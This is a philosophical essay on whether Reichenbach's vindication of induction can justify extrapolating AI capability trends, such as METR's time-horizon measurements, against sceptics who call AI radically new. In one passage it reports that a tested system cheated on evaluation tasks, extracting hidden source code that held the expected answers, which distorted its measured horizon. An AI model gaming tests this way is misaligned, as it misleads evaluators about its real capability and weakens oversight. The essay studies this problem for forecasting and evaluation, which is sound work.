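Salmon tried to eliminate the rival rules by showing that they contradict themselves. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), he imposed two requirements on any rule for estimating limits. His normalizing conditions make estimates behave like frequencies, so none may be negative, and the estimates for non-overlapping kinds that cover every case must add up to 1. His criterion of linguistic invariance forbids a rule to give different estimates for the same evidence described in different words.

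Suppose seven of ten balls drawn from an urn are red. The rule that subtracts 5/*n* gives 0.20 for red. For balls of other colours it gives 3/10 − 5/10, which the repair turns into 0. The two estimates add to 0.20 instead of 1, so the rule violates the normalizing conditions.

Laplace's rule gives 8/12 for red and 4/12 for the rest, which sum to 1. Its usual general form adds one imaginary case for each kind of ball, so the estimate depends on how the observer sorts them. If she sorts the balls into red and not red, her estimate for red is 8/12, or 0.67. If she sorts the same balls into red, blue and green, it is 8/13, or 0.62. The straight rule gives 0.70 either way.

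This is a real objection to rules that apply one formula to every feature. Brian Skyrms and Ian Hacking, among others, replied to Salmon. One difficulty is that the straight rule itself leads to contradictions if the vocabulary includes words like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Salmon therefore had to restrict the vocabulary, and that restriction needs its own defence.

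The two requirements also do not eliminate every rival. One such rival uses only the frequency in the second half of the record. It converges, its estimates add up to 1, and they do not depend on vocabulary. If all of the first five cases were successes and only two of the last five were, it gives 0.40, while the straight rule gives 0.70. To exclude it, we would have to require that the order of the cases make no difference. An observer who suspects that conditions are changing has good reason to reject that requirement.

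Salmon's argument therefore serves the aim of making estimates consistent with one another and independent of wording, but such estimates can still be far from the limit. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, still held that the programme could succeed with some additional considerations. In the same volume, Kelly (1991), in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, reported that the vindication had almost no followers left among philosophers, though it had inspired the mathematical field of learning theory.

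### Rules that no rival outpaces

If many rules reach the limit, perhaps we should prefer those that get there fastest. In 1994 the philosopher Cory Juhl made this idea precise. For a given series and margin, one rule beats another if its estimates settle permanently within that margin of the limit at an earlier case. One rule is faster than another if it beats the other for at least one series and margin, and the other never beats it. A convergent rule is speed-optimal if no convergent rule is faster.

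Juhl proved that the straight rule is speed-optimal and that uncountably many convergent rules are not. Nielsen and Wofsey give an example of a rule that is not speed-optimal. It follows the straight rule, except that after two failures in a row at the start it gives 0.5 instead of 0. After one failure, this rule gives 0, but its next estimate will be 0.5 whatever happens, since one failure and one success also give 0.5. A forecaster could therefore give 0.5 right after the first failure without ever converging more slowly, and if successes and failures alternate from then on, she would get within 0.2 of the limit one case earlier.

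However, other rules also pass. Juhl showed that a convergent rule is speed-optimal if a success never lowers its estimate and a failure never raises it. Laplace's rule and the rule that subtracts 5/*n* both meet this condition. The estimates 0.70, 0.67 and 0.20 therefore all come from speed-optimal rules.

Juhl left open whether speed-optimality restricts short-run estimates at all. Nielsen and Wofsey proved that it does and identified the exact restriction, which they call dynamic coherence. Today's estimate must lie between the lowest and highest estimates that the forecaster might give next. For example, she cannot estimate 0.5 today if she will estimate 0.6 tomorrow no matter what she observes.

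They present this as an answer to the complaint that long-run standards leave the short run unconstrained. The answer is limited because it restricts how a forecaster's estimates relate to one another, not what any one of them may be. Their proof shows how little it excludes. A forecaster could keep her estimate at 0.05 through the first ten cases, whatever happened in them, then discard those cases, count the 0.05 as a single observation and average it with whatever came later. If the eleventh case were a success, her estimate would jump to 1.05/2, or about 0.53. This rule is convergent, dynamically coherent and speed-optimal.

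### Few changes of mind

Learning theorists study which methods are sure to settle on the right answer eventually, then add other aims to choose among them. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) adds that a method should be fast, meaning that any other reliable method that is sometimes quicker is also sometimes slower, and that it should keep the maximum number of times it might change its answer as low as possible.

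In his simplest example, a physicist wants to know whether a certain particle exists. Schulte assumes that if it does, some experiment will eventually detect it. A physicist who answers no until an experiment detects the particle changes her mind at most once. A colleague who starts by answering yes must switch to no at some point if the experiments keep failing, or he will be wrong forever if the particle doesn't exist. An experiment may detect the particle after he switches, and then he has to change his mind again. A third physicist who waits before answering avoids this second change but is slower than she needs to be. Schulte proves that only the first method is reliable and fast and also minimizes the maximum number of changes of mind.

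Unlike convergence alone, these aims determine what the physicist should say today. The same reasoning applies to a trend if we ask whether a capability that has doubled every six months will ever fail to double. A forecaster with all three aims should answer no until a doubling fails to occur.

That recommendation depends heavily on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose she knows that the doubling must stop someday, because nothing doubles forever, and wants to know when. She can avoid ever changing her mind by waiting for the failure before she names a date. If she wants to be fast, she must name a date earlier, and she will have to change it if the date passes without a failure, so no method satisfies both the aim of being fast and the aim of never changing her mind.

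Minimizing changes of mind also gives no guidance about frequencies, which were Reichenbach's subject. Suppose an observer knows that the limiting frequency is either 1/4 or 3/4. Whatever reliable method she uses, a series can tend towards 1/4 until she says 1/4, then towards 3/4 until she says 3/4, and alternate like this any number of times before settling down. There is therefore no maximum number of changes to minimize, and as Schulte notes, the criterion then has no interesting consequences.

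The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two further results of this kind. Kevin Kelly argued in 2007 that a preference for simpler hypotheses is the only way to reach the truth as efficiently as possible with the fewest retractions. Daniel Steel argued in 2010 that following a principle of induction is necessary and sufficient for being sure to reach the truth eventually. Both results depend on the chosen aims, a fixed list of hypotheses and an assumption about which sequences of data are possible. Colin Howson objected that they therefore do not give grounds for any particular inductive inference, which is what Hume had asked for. Steel replied that they solve a significant part of Hume's problem.

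### A decision due in two years

The forecaster's four readings were 7.5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes. If each half-year counts as a case, she has seen three doublings in three cases, and her forecast of 16 hours in two years requires four more. If she treats each estimate as the chance that the next half-year will bring a doubling, and updates it after each doubling, Laplace's rule gives 4/5, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/8. Multiplying these gives a 1/2 chance of all four doublings. The table compares this result with those of the straight rule and a sceptic's rule that adds five imaginary failures to the record.

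| Rule | Chance of the next doubling | Chance of four more |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Five imaginary failures | 0.38 | 0.05 |

All three rules converge and are speed-optimal, but the chance they give of reaching 16 hours ranges from 5 percent to certainty. Further readings would eventually bring their estimates together, but only four will arrive before the decision, and no theorem shows that four are enough.

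Reichenbach justified a blind posit by pointing out that people can correct it as they go along. A government that has to pass or reject a law in two years may not get the chance. Creary argued that to apply a probability to individual events, a person must know the probability, what is at stake, and that she will deal with almost all the members of the series. The government knows at most what is at stake. To choose among the three rules, it needs evidence about how trends of this kind usually develop, which the convergence proof cannot provide.

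## Applying a rule for frequencies to a growing trend

Reichenbach wrote his rule for yes-or-no cases, such as whether a person who ate a death cap died. The length of task that an AI system can complete is not a proportion, so a forecaster has to translate it before she can use the rule. She could count each half-year as a doubling or a failure to double, as in the last example, but then growth by a factor of 1.9 would count as a failure, the same as no growth. A better translation records how much the length grew in each half-year.

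### From shares to growth rates

The straight rule cannot use the level directly. A task length that doubles every six months eventually passes every number, so it has no limit. Its growth per period may settle, though. If Lₖ is the reading after *k* half-years, the growth during that half-year, measured in doublings, is

gₖ = log₂(Lₖ / Lₖ₋₁)

This is 1 if the level doubled, 0 if it stayed the same and −1 if it halved. The average over *n* half-years is

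(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n = log₂(Lₙ / L₀) / n

The straight rule becomes "expect the average past growth rate". Reichenbach's four-line proof still works when this average replaces the frequency, because the estimate and the quantity that converges are again the same number. A frequency is the special case of this average in which every gₖ is 1 or 0.

The forecaster's readings went from 7.5 to 60 minutes in three half-years, which is three doublings, or one per half-year. Only the first and last readings affect this average, so an error in the last one directly affects the forecast. If the true last reading was 45 minutes, the same calculation gives 8 hours in two years instead of 16. Forecasters therefore usually fit a line through all the readings.

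The guarantee is also less useful when the rule is applied to average growth instead of a frequency. After 99 cases, the hundredth can change a frequency by at most 0.01, but growth in a single period has no upper bound, so one period of very fast growth can raise the average by any amount.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers the growth rate, while the forecaster wants the level. Suppose the level doubles *n* − √*n* times in *n* half-years, so that its average growth approaches one doubling per half-year. A forecaster who projects that rate from the start is right about the limit, but her forecasts of the level keep getting worse. After 100 half-years, the level has doubled only 90 times, and her forecast is too high by a factor of 1,024. After 10,000 half-years, the average is 0.99 doublings per half-year, and her forecast is too high by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

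### Four forecasts from four readings

She could also project features other than the growth rate. Some forecasters expect an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling. In the standard version, the ratio of the level reached to the amount remaining below the ceiling grows by the same factor in each period. If the ceiling is 8 hours (480 minutes), that ratio was 7.5/472.5, or 1/63, at the first reading and 60/420, or 1/7, at the last, so it grew ninefold in three half-years. At that pace, the level would reach 5.8 hours two years after the last reading.

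Others expect growth to speed up, for example with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The table compares these forecasts with the two from the start of the report.

| Shape | What the forecaster holds constant | Curve at the four dates, in minutes | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The latest gain, 30 minutes per half-year | −30, 0, 30, 60 | 3 hours |
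| S-shaped, ceiling of 8 hours | The growth of the ratio of level reached to distance left | 7.5, 15.3, 30.8, 60 | 5.8 hours |
| Exponential | The doubling time | 7.5, 15, 30, 60 | 16 hours |
| Faster than exponential | The percentage by which each doubling time shortens | 7.5, 14.0, 27.8, 60 | 90 hours |

The straight line clearly fails to match the early readings. The other three curves stay within 8 percent of them, so a modest measurement error would make it impossible to tell which is correct. Yet their forecasts range from under 6 hours to 90 hours. On the fastest curve, the level becomes infinite about four years after the last reading.

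All four forecasters use the straight rule, and Reichenbach's guarantee holds for each if the feature she chose approaches a stable value. His argument gives none of them a reason to switch to a different feature, because it applies only after someone has chosen what to count. Goodman's "grue" problem is the general form of this difficulty. Norton answers that only facts about the domain can justify a projection.

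### METR's time horizons

The best-known real series of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 percent time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have an AI system attempt each task several times. They then fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task, measured by the time those people took. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

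According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours.

Each reading already results from an induction. The success rates are observed frequencies, so Reichenbach's rule applies to them directly. METR fits curves to these rates and projects a growth rate from the curves.

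METR assumes exponential growth. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

The invented readings illustrate this. A ceiling of 100 hours fits them to within half a percent and gives a forecast of 14 hours, whereas the ceiling of 8 hours gave 5.8 hours. This is a reason not to try to estimate the ceiling from early data, but it does not settle whether a ceiling exists.

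The choice of scale matters too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth, which they called "entirely empirical" because the horizons are calculated without using release dates. But even if the length of the tasks AI systems can do, measured in human working time, grows at a steady rate, their difficulty may not.

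In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compared METR's chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Progress looks linear on the index and exponential on METR's scale. He argued that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. If METR's hours were the true scale of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be larger than all the progress before it.

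A forecaster can project either scale and convert the result into the other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. A converted forecast also depends on this past regularity continuing.

### One starting point and three doubling times

In January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) published horizons based on a larger set of tasks. The longest belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. METR also published three doubling times, which differ in how far back the trend line begins. If *d* is the doubling time in days, the projected horizon *t* days after November 2025 is

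320 × 2^(t/d) minutes

For one year ahead, *t* is 365.

| Trend line begins | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.12 | 93 hours |

These three forecasts share a starting level, a shape and a projected feature. They differ only in which years of data they use, but they range from 19 to 93 hours. Reichenbach's guarantee gives no reason to prefer one over another. Dropping a finite number of early periods never changes a long-run average, so if the growth rate has a limit, the estimates from all three windows converge to it. This is the problem of the many convergent rules again.

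The literal straight rule, which uses only the two ends of the series, gives a different projection, 29 hours. METR put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, and growth from there to 320 minutes is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one about every 150 days.

People justify their choice of window with evidence other than the averages themselves. A long window smooths out measurement errors. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods, because the measurements are too noisy. For example, the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, even though the newer model was obviously more capable.

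A short window is better if conditions have changed, but they may change again. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the recent fast pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. This claim about what drives the series needs its own evidence.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new set was probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty.

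The starting level is also uncertain, since METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The forecast for November 2026 is 10 hours with the low end and the longest doubling time, and 211 hours with the high end and the shortest.

METR then found that a penalty in its software had made the fitted curves too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of the strongest systems. When METR (2026) removed the penalty in March, the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less. If the full 20 percent applied to Opus 4.5, the three projections would drop to about 15, 30 and 74 hours. They should drop a little further, because lowering recent horizons more than earlier ones also lengthens the doubling time.

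Forecasters also disagree about which series to use. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. Naam looked instead at the work that researchers inside AI companies give to their systems. At 80 percent success, he put the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A projection of METR's benchmark gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than a projection of METR's chart implies. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he had to compare his results with projections because METR had not measured the newest systems. But the difference is large enough that a forecaster has to decide which kind of work she is forecasting before she extrapolates a trend.

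### Scores that cannot pass 100 percent

Many AI trends concern scores rather than task lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its coding agents complete on their own. The share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, which is one doubling in seven months. Here are three ways to continue it:

| What the forecaster holds constant | May 2027 | December 2027 |
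|---|---|---|
| The doubling time | 92% | 184% |
| The gain of 23 percentage points | 69% | 92% |
| The growth of the odds, the ratio of successes to failures | 71% | 87% |

A success rate of 184 percent is impossible, so the doubling has to stop. If the rate instead rose by 23 points each time, it would still pass 100 percent, only later, reaching 115 percent the following July.

The score's upper bound creates a more serious problem for the vindication than one bad forecast. A score that starts at 23 percent can double only 2.1 times before it reaches 100. If it never falls below its starting value, its average growth after *n* periods is at most 2.1/*n* doublings per period, which shrinks to zero. The average growth rate therefore has a limit of zero, and the straight rule will converge to it, as Reichenbach promised. But the forecaster could have worked out that limit before collecting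 any data. It is the same whether the score stalls at 50 percent or climbs to 99, and whether that takes a year or a century, so she can't use it to predict how high the score will go or when, which is what she wanted to know.

She can avoid the problem by projecting the odds, which can grow by a constant factor forever without taking the score past 100 percent. But she has to know the ceiling, and it may be lower than 100. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the curve would flatten at 80 percent, and the same two readings would give 66 percent for May 2027 instead of 71. The guarantee now applies to a feature she chose because she already had a view about how the series would end.

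The definition of a time horizon sets no upper limit, but there may be one in practice. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for forty years works 80,000 hours. If that is the longest task one person could do, the horizon of Opus 4.5 could double only about 14 times before reaching the limit. That would take between 3 and 7.5 years, depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used. Including tasks for whole teams might raise the limit, but METR's method of timing individuals would not apply to them.

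Lewis also argued that METR's horizon behaves like an exponential function of a system's total score on METR's tasks. That score cannot exceed full marks, so METR can only measure horizons up to a certain length, even if capability has no limit.

### A trend that only has to last two years

The forecaster can fairly answer that the limit doesn't matter to her. She only needs the doubling to continue for two years, which it can do even if the curve flattens in 2040. People often rely on trends that will end. A doctor can predict a six-year-old's height next year from recent growth, while knowing that the child will eventually stop growing.

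But the proof was about limits. As with frequencies, once she sets a deadline she can no longer claim that her method will succeed if any method can. If the true curve has a ceiling of 8 hours, for instance, the colleague who projects an S-shape gets the right answer, while her forecast is nearly three times the correct figure.

She has to assume that the steady stretch includes the next two years and that the years in her average all belong to it. The second assumption raises the choice of window again. Together, these assumptions amount to a uniformity principle for one series over a few years. This is much weaker than the general principle Hume attacked, but Reichenbach had hoped to do without any such principle.

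The length of the record alone cannot justify this assumption. The S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 8 hours stays within 3 percent of steady doubling for eighteen months and then falls far behind it. The doctor's confidence comes from knowing how other children grew. A forecaster might likewise cite companies' plans to buy computing power, or the history of other technologies. Good evidence of this kind may justify a two-year projection, but the argument then no longer relies on Reichenbach's vindication.

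### When the readings run out

People can correct a blind posit only while new observations keep arriving. METR noted on its chart in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three projections for November 2026 exceeded 16 hours, including the slowest, which assumed no acceleration.

METR's set has no task longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had to estimate how long the rest would take. When a system solves most of the hardest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

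METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon at about 12 hours. The interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In its March post, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than the model's real performance, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With fewer failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

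In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and met a different problem. The system often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
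| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three January doubling times, projected to June 2026, give roughly 11, 16 and 28 hours. The slowest trend looks exactly right if cheating counts as failure, but even the fastest looks much too slow if METR discards attempts that involved cheating. Neither comparison tests the forecasts, because METR did not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement.

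METR still had to judge whether the system was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks, partly because of other test scores and partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It is sensible to check one induction against another, as chemists did when they used copper and iron to correct their record of carbon. But a judgment that relies on the trend cannot independently test it. If capabilities had jumped well above the trend, this part of METR's reasoning would have made the jump harder to notice.

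Longer tasks are the obvious remedy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker at work that needs judgment. Joining the new results to the old ones assumes that both sets of tasks measure the same thing, and the January change showed how much a new set can alter the slope.

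One of the new tasks asked AI systems to design tests for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. A forecaster can apply the original straight rule to that result and expect no future designs to be useful, but she cannot project a growth trend from it, because any growth rate applied to zero gives zero.

A forecaster may also lack readings because they are not public. Whether growth will speed up depends partly on how much AI systems now accelerate AI research, which METR examined inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. An outside forecaster therefore cannot use the redacted evidence to correct her posit when choosing between the exponential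 curve and the faster one.

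## What "radically new" can mean and what each meaning does to the argument

A forecaster can run out of readings because the tests are too easy or because a company keeps its results secret. Some people think her readings were never worth much. Advanced AI is radically new, they say, so past measurements are no guide to it. The phrase covers at least four claims, and a person can hold some of them while rejecting others:

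- Nobody has observed anything in the domain yet.
- The domain has its own record, but no case from outside it is relevant.
- The domain has stopped behaving as it used to.
- Nothing in the domain has a stable frequency, however long anyone watches.

Reichenbach's argument fares differently under each, so it has to be run four times.

### Nothing observed yet

With no cases, the observed frequency is 0/0, which is undefined, so the straight rule gives no estimate. This doesn't refute the guarantee, which concerns estimates made as cases come in. But for now, someone who follows the rule can only start observing.

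Many people in this position would call the odds even, relying on the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable when we have no reason to prefer one of them. Reichenbach rejected this principle, arguing that if we have no reason to expect one face of a die more than another, we also have no reason to think the faces are equally probable.

He added that the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose a new kind of machine will take between 1 and 4 hours to do a job. If every time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 2 hours is 1/3. But the machine's speed is then between a quarter of a job and one job per hour, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, that chance is 2/3. Someone who knows nothing about the machine has no reason to treat times, rather than speeds, as equally likely.

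The principle does give the right answer for a die. Reichenbach explained that people know more about a die than the principle mentions, including general facts about how such physical processes behave. People also know more than the principle mentions about most domains that nobody has observed. Newton's theory of gravitation implied that a ball of lead attracts other bodies, which Henry Cavendish later confirmed in the laboratory. Einstein predicted that the sun's gravity bends starlight before astronomers had confirmed it. In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach argued that neither man was guessing, because each had found a simple law that covered many earlier observations as well as the new case.

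A lack of observations prevents a forecast only if other domains can't inform it either. AI as a whole doesn't lack observations, since METR's series begins with systems from 2019. Someone might still say that a kind of system nobody has built lacks them. Whether such a system would belong to a new domain or be the next point on an old curve depends on how people draw the boundary between domains, and they need evidence to draw it well.

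### A record but no precedent

Now suppose that AI has a history but nothing else resembles it, so that steam engines and vaccines are no guide. The forecaster can still apply Reichenbach's argument to AI's own history, because the argument does not depend on any other series. If the growth rate has a limit, her estimates will approach it, and if it has no limit, nobody can find one.

If AI is unlike anything before it, as people often say when arguing that we should distrust the trend, the sceptic loses at least as much as the forecaster. One of the sceptic's best arguments for a slowdown is that growth in other technologies has levelled off, and she can't use it if those technologies are irrelevant to AI.

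Without other series, the forecaster also cannot find out how much weight her estimate deserves. Reichenbach thought the lack of other series would hurt her even more if she wanted to extend a curve. He considered a physicist who has plotted some measurements and wants to find the law behind them. The physicist can join the points with straight lines and redraw the lines whenever he measures another point. Reichenbach argued that this procedure will eventually approximate the continuous curve, if there is one. A smooth curve is better because it also approximates the rate of change, which jumps at every corner in a chain of straight lines.

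This vindication is of the same kind as the one for frequencies, but it works only between the measured points. Smooth curves that nearly coincide between those points can separate widely beyond the last one, as the exponential and S-shaped curves did, with forecasts of 16 and 5.8 hours. Reichenbach concluded that the measurements alone never justify an extrapolation "of any considerable length", so a physicist who has nothing else to go on should admit that he does not know.

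A forecast always lies beyond the last data point. Reichenbach gave no figure for "considerable", but the forecaster wants to see two years ahead, which is longer than the eighteen months her four readings cover.

We can consistently let her estimate a limiting frequency while forbidding her to extend a curve, even though both are claims about the distant future. A limit stays fixed while she corrects her estimates of it, but the level of a growing quantity keeps changing.

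Reichenbach allowed long extrapolations when facts of another kind support them. For example, a physicist may know the form of a curve from theory and take measurements only to fix its constants. In *The Thomas-Nolt Dispute*, David Hitchcock likewise held that rational extrapolation usually relies on plenty of specific background knowledge and need not also assume that nature as a whole is uniform. He found that even a perfectly uniform record does not necessarily make it very probable that the next case will be the same. If AI has no precedent, the forecaster has little such background knowledge. She may still use the straight rule, but on Reichenbach's account she should not project the curve very far.

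### A break with the past

Some people accept that AI, or the economy around it, had regularities until recently, but think those regularities no longer hold. Such a break can greatly delay the straight rule's convergence, but it cannot change the value the rule converges to, because a finite number of early cases has no effect on a limit.

Suppose that an event happened in 90 of the first 100 cases, and that from then on it happens in exactly one case in ten. After *m* new cases, the straight rule's estimate is

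(90 + 0.1*m*) / (100 + *m*)

The limit is 0.1, so the error is

80 / (100 + *m*)

To bring this down to 0.05, the observer needs 1,500 new cases. If one case comes in each week, that takes nearly 29 years.

A longer record makes the problem worse. If the old pattern had lasted for 1,000 cases instead of 100, she would need 15,000 new cases. After a break, the old data keep the estimate wrong, even though people normally trust a forecast more when it draws on more data.

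She could ignore old cases. The table compares the straight rule with two ways of doing this, assuming that successes and failures are spread evenly within each period.

| New cases | All cases | Latest 100 cases | Latest half of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

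Both alternatives reach the new frequency within 100 cases, but the rule that always uses the latest 100 no longer has Reichenbach's guarantee. If the new cases behave like independent draws with a 10 percent chance of success, its estimate will be off by more than 0.05 about 6 percent of the time, however many cases accumulate. The rule that uses the latest half of the record keeps the guarantee because the amount of data it uses keeps growing. But when there has been no break, it throws away half of the good data, which makes its typical error about 1.4 times as large.

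Under the vindication, the observer may use either all of the record or only the latest half, since both rules converge. She may also start again from a chosen date, as long as she does so only a finite number of times. But an enthusiast who restarts his record after every failure will have only successes in it, so his estimate will be 1 whatever the true frequency is.

She needs evidence of a break to justify discarding data. Suppose the next three cases after the first hundred are all failures. If the old frequency still holds and the cases are independent, the chance of this is 0.1³, or 0.001. If the frequency has just dropped to 0.1, the chance is 0.9³, or 0.729. Three failures are therefore 729 times as likely after such a break as without one.

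That sounds decisive, but it isn't. If only one series in 10,000 breaks in this way at such a point, the chance that this one has is

0.0001 × 0.729 / (0.0001 × 0.729 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or about 7 percent.

If one series in ten breaks, the same calculation gives 99 percent. David Hitchcock drew the general lesson that evidence can be very likely on one hypothesis and very unlikely on all of its competitors without making that hypothesis very probable. An observer has to know how often series of this sort break, which she can learn only from other series. If AI has no precedent, she cannot learn it. Someone who says that AI is unlike everything else and that its recent record shows a break has given up much of the evidence that would help establish the break.

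A forecaster who starts her trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 is also claiming that there was a break, and she needs evidence for it beyond the steeper slope.

### No stable frequencies at all

The most extreme claim is that no relative frequency in the domain ever converges to a limit. If so, the straight rule fails, as Reichenbach accepted from the beginning.

This claim is stronger than it sounds, because a domain can surprise people constantly and still have stable frequencies. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but heads comes up about half the time.

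Even a series whose frequency never settles may be easy to predict. Suppose a series alternates between periods in which nine cases in ten are successes and periods in which only one in ten is, and each period is ten times as long as the one before. The overall frequency eventually keeps swinging between about 0.17 and 0.83. But someone who always expects the next case to match the majority of the last ten will be right about nine times in ten. Reichenbach counted such a series as predictable because the high-success periods and the low-success periods each form a series with a limit.

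A truly lawless domain could contain no series like these either. Each prediction method's success rate would also have to keep changing without settling, since otherwise it would be a stable frequency in the domain. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, distinguishes how reliable a method is within its domain of application from whether a world contains anything in that domain. The straight rule is completely reliable in the long run for series with limits, but the claim about AI is that it contains no such series.

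If the sceptic is right that AI is lawless, she has no grounds for any forecast, reassuring or alarming. If no growth rate persists, there is no reason to expect a plateau to persist either, so she cannot conclude, as people who call AI lawless often do, that the doubling will soon stop. She has no better grounds for expecting 3 hours than 16 or 90. She also cannot infer from the absence of anything terrible so far that nothing terrible will happen. Her claim only gives her a reason not to forecast, and whether someone with a decision to make can do without a forecast is a separate question.

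The sceptic also has to say how she knows that the domain lacks stable frequencies. Reichenbach thought Hume had confused not knowing whether we will succeed with knowing that we will fail, and that only the second makes trying pointless. The domain's record can't show that we will fail, because any finite record could continue into a series that has a limit or into one that doesn't. If she appeals to a long history of failed forecasts about AI, she is relying on a stable frequency of failure, which contradicts her claim.

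She could defend a weaker claim, that whatever stability AI has will not become apparent in time to be useful. This claim allows that limits exist and denies only that there is a practical limit within, say, the next two years. A history of failed two-year forecasts would be good evidence for it, and she could cite that history without contradicting herself. But she would then be using induction to judge forecasts about AI, so she would no longer be exempting AI from induction.

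### Induction everywhere except here

Most people who doubt AI forecasts have no theory about limits. Their policy is to use induction everywhere except in forecasting AI.

Philosophers have paid little attention to policies like this. They have mostly discussed total opponents of induction, such as people who guess at random or always predict the opposite of what past experience suggests. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, points out that nobody does or could reject induction all the time. He thinks its only serious rival is ordinary induction with occasional exceptions.

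Pitts found a rare example of the more realistic rival in a 1977 passage by the philosopher John Clendinnen. Clendinnen imagined a clairvoyant who normally accepts what science predicts. On two or three occasions he predicts something else, and he is right each time. His overall record is slightly better than science's, and his method does not reduce to induction.

Pitts also discusses Abraham, who in Genesis prepares to sacrifice his son Isaac although God has promised him descendants through Isaac. Ordinary experience suggests that Isaac will have no children if he dies. On Pitts's reading, Abraham remembers that Isaac was born to a woman past childbearing age, as God had promised, and concludes that God's promises are a better guide than ordinary experience this time too. Pitts leaves aside whether any of this happened and uses the story to show how someone can trust ordinary regularities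 for most purposes and still believe he has good grounds for an exception.

The AI sceptic differs from both men because she may make no prediction of her own. Pitts takes the term "intermittent players" from the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn, who use it for people who predict some events but not others, as opposed to "persistent players", who predict every one. The sceptic is an intermittent player if she makes no prediction about AI, but she resembles the clairvoyant if she predicts that AI will stall.

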